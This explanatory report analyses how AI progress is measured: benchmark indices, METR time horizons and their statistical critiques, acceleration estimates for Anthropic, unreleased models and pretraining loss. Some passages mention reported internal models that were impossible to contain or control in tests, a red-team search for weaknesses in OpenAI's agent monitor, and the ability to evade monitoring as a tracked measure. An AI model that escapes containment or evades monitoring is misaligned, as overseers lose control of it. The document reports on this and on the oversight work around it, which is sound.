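The 5% figure counts only errors that differ from model to model. If every developer trains towards the same kinds of benchmarks, all the scores may be too high, and adding more models won't correct that.

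A constant error doesn't change the slope of a trend. If every score is 3 points too high, the whole line moves up but is just as steep. If the overstatement grows by 2 points a year, however, true progress of 12 points a year will look like 14, and including more models in the trend won't correct the error.

Errors that all the models share affect ranks less than trends, because two labs that inflate their scores equally stay in the same order. Trends, however, are less affected by chance.

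One check on a trend is to see whether a measure with different tasks and different units gives a similar answer.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon expresses ability in hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. A model then tries each task about six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

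log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the task's length in minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds are zero when the chance of success is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

A hypothetical model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2⁷ = 128 minutes. It has a 65% chance of completing a task half that long and a 35% chance of completing one twice as long. Its 80% horizon is 26 minutes.

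A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model can be reliable on some and fail consistently on others. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, rather than by someone who already knows the code.

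### The ceiling

The time horizon can keep rising only while the test set includes tasks that the best models fail. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) doubled the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more, but only to 31 out of 228. METR had measured human times for just five of those 31 and used estimates for the others.

The best models soon reached the end of this range. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. The intervals overlap almost completely, although outsiders' ECI estimates put Mythos Preview about six points ahead. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

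In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of much longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. The ECI's rise of 14 points a year implies a similar doubling time of 4.3 months, if 5 points still correspond to one doubling, as they did when Epoch AI launched the index. This agreement makes it less likely that either trend comes from one odd set of tests, but both measures give a lot of weight to programming, so they could share a bias.

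The update also included work that is harder to check automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A fast trend on tasks with clear answers may therefore be weak evidence of how fast models are improving at judgement.

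### Uncertain hours, steadier growth

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

Growth rates changed less. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for models since 2024. Over the full period from 2019, it stayed at 196 days. Still, a fall of about a fifth is substantial given that most of the tasks did not change.

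Errors in the human times also affect the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, although the people who failed would probably have needed longer. Accounting for these attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

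If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the doubling time is unchanged, because the trend measures how quickly horizons multiply. The doubling time is wrong only if the error changes with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test one such error, which would arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers. If a strong engineer finishes a task in 8 hours that would take a typical engineer 16, METR would underestimate the horizons of the newest models, and true growth would be faster than its chart shows.

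A different criticism concerns what a doubling means. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, both statisticians, replaced that assumption with a flexible curve:

log-odds of success = α − β × *f*(log₂ *t*)

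where *f* can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others. The curve turned out to be nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a 2-minute one. Elsewhere it was close to a straight line. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The new method predicted results left out of the fitting better on all twelve measures they used, mostly because it did better for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

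Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted their direct estimates of ability, α, on a suitable scale, the points almost matched METR's original chart. METR's straight-line assumption gave the wrong number of minutes for some models, but its estimates apparently still tracked their ability well. The chart may therefore show how ability has grown more accurately than it shows how long a task each model can do.

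The problem could return with longer tasks. The data went up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether the curve stays straight beyond that. Horizons could rise sharply after a modest gain in ability if the curve has another flat stretch, or stall while models keep improving if it gets steeper.

### When the trend itself changes

Even a precisely measured trend can fail when the speed of progress changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a change in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on the programming benchmark WeirdML.

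Epoch AI tried eight growth curves on each measure, including a single straight line, two separate lines for models with and without reasoning, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data and measured the curve's errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than checking how well a curve matches the data it was fitted to, because a flexible curve can follow past results closely and still predict badly.

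Two separate lines fit the data best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, after which progress was two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

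Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well as the two lines, so the test is much better evidence that progress accelerated than of its exact speed. Curves that fit past data about equally well can give very different forecasts a year or two ahead. The two-line curve's designers also knew when reasoning models arrived, an advantage no forecaster in mid-2024 would have had.

On the ECI, the frontier sped up from 6 points a year to 14. Extending the slower trend to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but Fable 5 scored 162.5. The forecast would have been nearly 19 points too low, equal to 16 months of progress at the faster rate. Forecasters could not have anticipated an error this large from the measurement error in the scores.

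Breaks in a trend are also slow to show up. Epoch AI publishes a 90% range for the next record-setting model, and by mid-November 2026 the top of that range was 6 points above the trend line. If the frontier had begun advancing twice as fast the day after Fable 5's release, it would have taken about five months to rise above the range.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, shows how hard it is to tell whether progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models up to June, predicted a score of 165 to 166 for that month. Astra's first score was 166, matching the trend. Epoch AI later revised it to 169, roughly the score expected if progress had doubled in speed. But it had also revised Claude Fable 5.1's score upwards, so the gap between Astra's new score and the old line could come from a change in the scale rather than faster progress.

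### Mythos Preview and the choice of trend line

People began arguing in April 2026 about whether Mythos Preview showed that progress had sped up again. Anthropic measured the model on its own index, the AECI, and compared it with a trend line through eight earlier Claude models. That line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above the same line.

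Anthropic also estimated how much its progress had accelerated, but the result depended on where it placed the break in the trend. Progress after the break was 1.9 times as fast as before if the break was at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it was at Opus 4.6. The second figure depends mostly on two models released two months apart, and the last row of the table above shows that such a pair is weak evidence.

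Mythos Preview looked much less unusual in outsiders' estimates. Outsiders converted its score to an ECI of 161 to 161.5, when the frontier's trend line stood at about 159.5. That gap of 1.5 to 2 points is well within the normal range for a record-setting model.

Most of the disagreement disappears once you notice that the two sides used different lines. Anthropic compared the model with its own earlier models, while the ECI line follows the best model from any lab. Six Claude models set company records on the ECI from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to February 2026. A line through them rises by 13.7 points a year and reaches 155.3 by the date of Mythos Preview's announcement. The outsiders' estimates are about 6 points above that line, almost the same as on the AECI. Anthropic had been slightly behind the frontier and moved slightly ahead of it, which was a big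 step for the company and an ordinary one for the field. (The close match is no surprise, since the outsiders started from Anthropic's figures.)

Anthropic's next few models suggest that it made a single jump rather than starting to progress faster. On the ECI, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were within about half a point of the company's old trend line, while Fable 5 was almost 5 points above it. If the whole company had sped up in April, Opus 4.8 should have scored higher by the end of May. A larger model, or some other change specific to Mythos Preview and Fable 5, would explain the pattern better.

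Later evidence suggests that Anthropic's models both jumped in capability and began improving faster. In November, METR published an AECI graph that included unreleased models, and argued that a jump alone could not account for the data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with several lines and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fit quite well. How the gain is split between the two makes a large difference to forecasts, because a jump happens once but a steeper slope adds to the gain every month.

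### The frontier's trend and one lab's

The line through those six Claude models also shows how uncertain a single lab's trend is. Its slope has a standard error of about 2.2 points a year, compared with 0.6 for the frontier. The 95% range is roughly 8 to 20 points a year, compared with about 13 to 16 for the frontier. With so few models, a release two months later could be 6 points above or below the line without being clearly unusual, and Mythos Preview was right at that limit.

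A lab's release decisions add to the noise in its trend. It may skip a generation, hold a model back or release a larger one, and each choice shifts its trend line. The frontier's trend is steadier because another lab can set the next record. OpenAI produced ten of the thirteen record-setting reasoning models on the ECI, but without them the frontier would still have been at 162.5 in June 2026 because Anthropic released Fable 5.

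Uncertainty in the slopes makes it very hard to predict when one lab will overtake another. Suppose a lab is 2 points behind its rival and its score is rising 3 points a year faster. It should catch up in eight months. But if each slope has a standard error of 2.2 points a year, the difference between them has a standard error of about 3.1, so it isn't even clear that the lab is gaining on its rival.

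Forecasters nevertheless sometimes give one lab's trend a lot of weight. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. All of the group's forecasters came to expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, and the two ends imply very different futures, although METR had seen internal data that most forecasters cannot use.

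### How past extrapolations have done

Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a public forecast from the trend in time horizons. On January 14, 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth seemed to have sped up recently, she raised her central forecast to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. By early March, after Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, she had concluded that her forecasts were much too conservative.

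Her method was reasonable, but the result depended heavily on which part of the trend she extended. These projections start from the 5.3 hours that METR's revised tasks gave for Opus 4.5 in November 2025:

| Trend used | Doubling time | Projected horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 120 hours |

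The longest period gives the smallest statistical error, but it includes years when progress was slower. A recent period excludes those years but includes fewer models. No rule settles the choice in advance, and the projections differ by a factor of more than five.

Others made the same kind of mistake. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

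These misses suggest that forecasters should have trusted the recent trend more. But they don't amount to many independent tests, because the forecasts all covered roughly the same period, and one acceleration could have made all of them too low. Someone who extends the fast trend now could forecast too high if progress slows.

The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks extrapolators are already wrong. He compared projected horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Extending METR's measure using the ECI put the frontier's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work, which works out to about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did.

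The difference in hours is strong evidence against reading a horizon as the length of an ordinary job that a model can do. METR gives a similar warning, since its tasks are clearly specified and most real work is not. The difference in growth is a more serious challenge to the trend, but it covers only four months. Staff may also give better models harder work, which can hide the models' improvement. Repeating a test on a fixed sample of real office tasks, with human times measured in advance, would separate model improvement from changes in task difficulty.

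## Unreleased models and evaluators with inside access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but its staff had been using the model, or possibly an earlier version, since February 24. Ordinary customers got a related model, Claude Fable 5, only in June.

Anthropic's best public model in March was therefore still Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders later estimated that Mythos Preview was about six ECI points better, which is about five months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year. If the February version was as capable as the announced one, anyone who judged Anthropic by its public models in March underrated it by that much.

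### Delayed and withheld models

Some models may never be released, even late as Mythos Preview was. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has no plans to ship an internal model called Model 2, which it disclosed in its August 2026 risk report covering the period to July 15.

A constant delay does little harm to a trend line. If a lab always releases its best model three months after finishing it, the public line is as steep as the true one but runs three months late. A changing delay does more damage, because

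public growth = true growth × (1 − *k*)

where *k* is the number of years by which the delay lengthens each year. Suppose true growth is 14 points a year and the delay goes from one month to four over the year. Then *k* is 0.25, and the public line rises by only 10.5 points. Outsiders would see a slowdown that never happened. If the lab later shortened its delay, they would see a false acceleration.

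Hidden models have already changed one estimate of a lab's speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including Anthropic's recent internal models in METR's November graph raised the company's estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

OpenAI apparently has unreleased models too. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can...* (Faisal, 2026), the sources described systems far more capable than anything either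 company had released, including some that were impossible to contain or control even in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models.

With that many sources, the basic claim is probably right, but nobody can convert "far more capable" into months. The claim applies to both companies, so it doesn't help show which is ahead. It matters more for labs further back, because if Moonshot or DeepSeek has no comparable unreleased models, its true lag is longer than public scores suggest.

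### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research offers much better evidence than leaks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and they held about 15 interviews with employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

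METR described its access as unprecedented. It saw measurements from both main stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. It also saw data on staffing and AI use. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

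METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic proposes the division of computing power as one of three measures for tracking AI development, along with the share of research that AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. The company has published its own figures for all three, but METR's assessment doesn't verify the one for computing power.

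One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague with no such conflict to review that person's work.

### The estimate of pace

The public part of METR's case rests mainly on Anthropic's own index, the AECI. It covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few results connect the internal data to the external data.

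This makes the AECI better for measuring Anthropic's pace than for comparing it with OpenAI. Anthropic can give all its recent models the same private tests, while a comparison between Claude and GPT depends on the few results that connect the two. Private tests also make it harder for outsiders' solutions to leak into training data. The scores are still the developer's own. METR could inspect them and question the staff, but that is different from running the tests itself.

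METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9, which is nearly triple the earlier rate.

METR's 1.9 is almost the same as Anthropic's April estimate with the break at Claude Opus 4.5. The underlying rates, quoted in *over eight months of progress in two*, were 15.5 AECI points a year before the break and 28.8 after it. Anthropic's estimate depended on very few models after the break. METR's uses more, including the unreleased ones, so the agreement makes it more likely that the change is lasting. But both estimates use the same index and some of the same models. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores the least certain.

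METR's overall conclusion also draws on evidence it could not publish. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on them tracks wider usefulness. In the opening summary of *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Scripps News left out this limit and reported that Anthropic was developing AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

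The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers told METR of "signs of life".

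### A fast lab can still be behind

A speed-up compares a lab with its own past, so it gives no information about rank. In this invented example, one lab has accelerated far more than the field but is still no faster:

| | Earlier growth, in points a year | Present growth, in points a year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | 10 | 19 | 1.9 |
| All labs' models together | 14 | 19.6 | 1.4 |

The lab's speed-up would be 1.9 whether it was leading or a year behind. Dividing 1.9 by 1.4 also doesn't show that the lab is now 36% faster than the field.

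The speed-ups in the table match METR's. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. The other is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case rivals' scores overstate their abilities and the 1.4 is harder to interpret. The difference matters for comparing labs, because the second explanation would mean that Anthropic's position is better than its benchmark scores suggest, while the first would have little bearing on its present position.

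In the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist comments on METR's findings and makes a related argument from the public ECI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and the whole frontier's trend sped up because OpenAI dominated it. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025. So each lab has sped up once, and the frontier's speed hasn't doubled twice.

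This could explain much of the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. METR's baseline period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so the field's baseline already includes more than a year of OpenAI's faster progress, while Anthropic's includes almost no faster progress. If so, the 1.9 figure partly measures Anthropic catching up with a change that OpenAI had already made.

nostalgebraist goes further and asks why Anthropic's break should not simply be the effect of large-scale training for reasoning, arriving a year late. That would leave less for AI assistance to explain. METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 leaves room for this, but METR had internal evidence about the current acceleration that nostalgebraist had not seen. The public scores alone can't separate the two causes, because both would make the line steeper at about the same time.

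The comment also describes Anthropic as having "become the frontier", which the released models don't clearly support. In Epoch AI's table of October 23, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was three points above Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic may be ahead if unreleased models count, but METR's assessment can't show that it is, because it covers only one lab.

METR has also worked inside OpenAI, where it spent three weeks with Redwood Research, another safety organisation, looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny. That work was on a different question, so it can't be used to compare OpenAI with another lab. To rank unreleased models, an evaluator would have to give several labs' models the same tests at about the same date, with similar effort settings and budgets.

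### The price of access

Anthropic could make redactions without METR's agreement, and its redactions removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

The reason is plausible. The material METR saw but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and a rival could certainly use some of these. But outsiders need the same material to check METR's conclusion, and they can't judge whether every cut was necessary.

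Besides disclosing the redactions, METR could state whether any finding depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. These rules stop a company from deleting the inconvenient parts and presenting the rest as complete.

Readers can't repeat the analysis, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. METR also reports that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator with the same access might reasonably have arrived at a different speed-up.

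METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It did criticise them here, which is mildly reassuring, but readers can't see what an evaluator chooses to leave out.

Three pieces of METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 had quite different terms:

| Published | Subject | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
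| September 1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release | Mainly Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and background on earlier models, plus a few tests of its own | Could review and edit METR's summary |
| October 20 | Misalignment section of the August risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto publication or redact any part, but redacted nothing |
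| November 5 | AI's effect on the pace of research | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

For the September evaluation, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model and could see its written reasoning. The tests included an open-ended research task and a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

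Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the October review "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not change any conclusions during the publication review.

Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to judge an evaluation, because an evaluator who sees more also sees more that the company wants to protect. Anthropic removed nothing from the review based on a single document but a great deal from the assessment based on eleven weeks of data.

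### What METR corrected

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what inside access can add even when outsiders can't see all the evidence. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. It also pointed to its own earlier research, which had shown how badly people estimate the effects of using such models. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative answer. This small error mattered more because the sample was small, and outsiders could hardly have found it from a summary.

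METR's larger objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research long before it could do all of it. If METR had only had Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

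METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but relied heavily on non-public evidence such as internal research tests and monitoring. A company can withhold evidence without redacting anything by publishing only a summary of it.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported at the time. METR could read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

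METR used the private figures to calculate the speed-up implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public description, "less than two". Both are accurate, but someone who read only "less than two" could reasonably have imagined 1.3.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

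The factor of two in the August report compares research with AI to the same research without it, while the 1.9 from the AECI compares recent progress with earlier progress. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in the AECI estimate, progress without AI's added help would be about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would multiply that by only about 1.6. Anthropic's models could therefore be improving nearly twice as fast as before even if AI falls well short of doubling the speed of research.

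### Pretraining loss

Labs can also measure their models by pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on benchmarks. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss for models going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 with his company's curve.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts. For a text of *N* tokens,

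loss = −(1/*N*) × (sum of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Raising that probability to 0.6 lowers the loss to 0.51. Some researchers use perplexity instead, which is e^loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

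Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A lab would promise not to cross each limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. Loss curves also give outsiders rare evidence about models that no customer can use.

But Anthropic's loss can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. Each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Code, for example, is usually more predictable than poetry, so a lab that tests on more code will report a lower loss. Token size matters too. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 200 on a passage. If one lab's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, the losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0.

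Faisal reports that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, and even those need to be compared with some care. In the example, the second lab's curve would also fall 25% more steeply for the same improvement, so it is safer to compare the dates at which the curves bend than their raw slopes.

Loss also misses much of what makes recent models capable. After pretraining, labs use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as programming and science problems and receives rewards for good results. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these examples from his post:

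| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10 points higher on the AECI than 3.5 Sonnet with almost no change in loss. At Anthropic's earlier rate of 15.5 points a year, that is nearly eight months of progress that a loss curve would not show. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had the same loss but were 15.5 points apart. Loss can even rank two models in the opposite order from the AECI. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

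The OpenAI scores come from Anthropic's index, which has few links between labs, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But an error of a few points wouldn't change the pattern.

Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool, because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as a limit. He argues that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, and that a lab could change its loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. A limit on loss could also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous.

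Kaplan would instead track several measures together: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and other labs. If the labs agreed on common tests, they could learn how their unreleased models compare, but the public would still have to wait for the labs, or an evaluator with permission, to publish the results.
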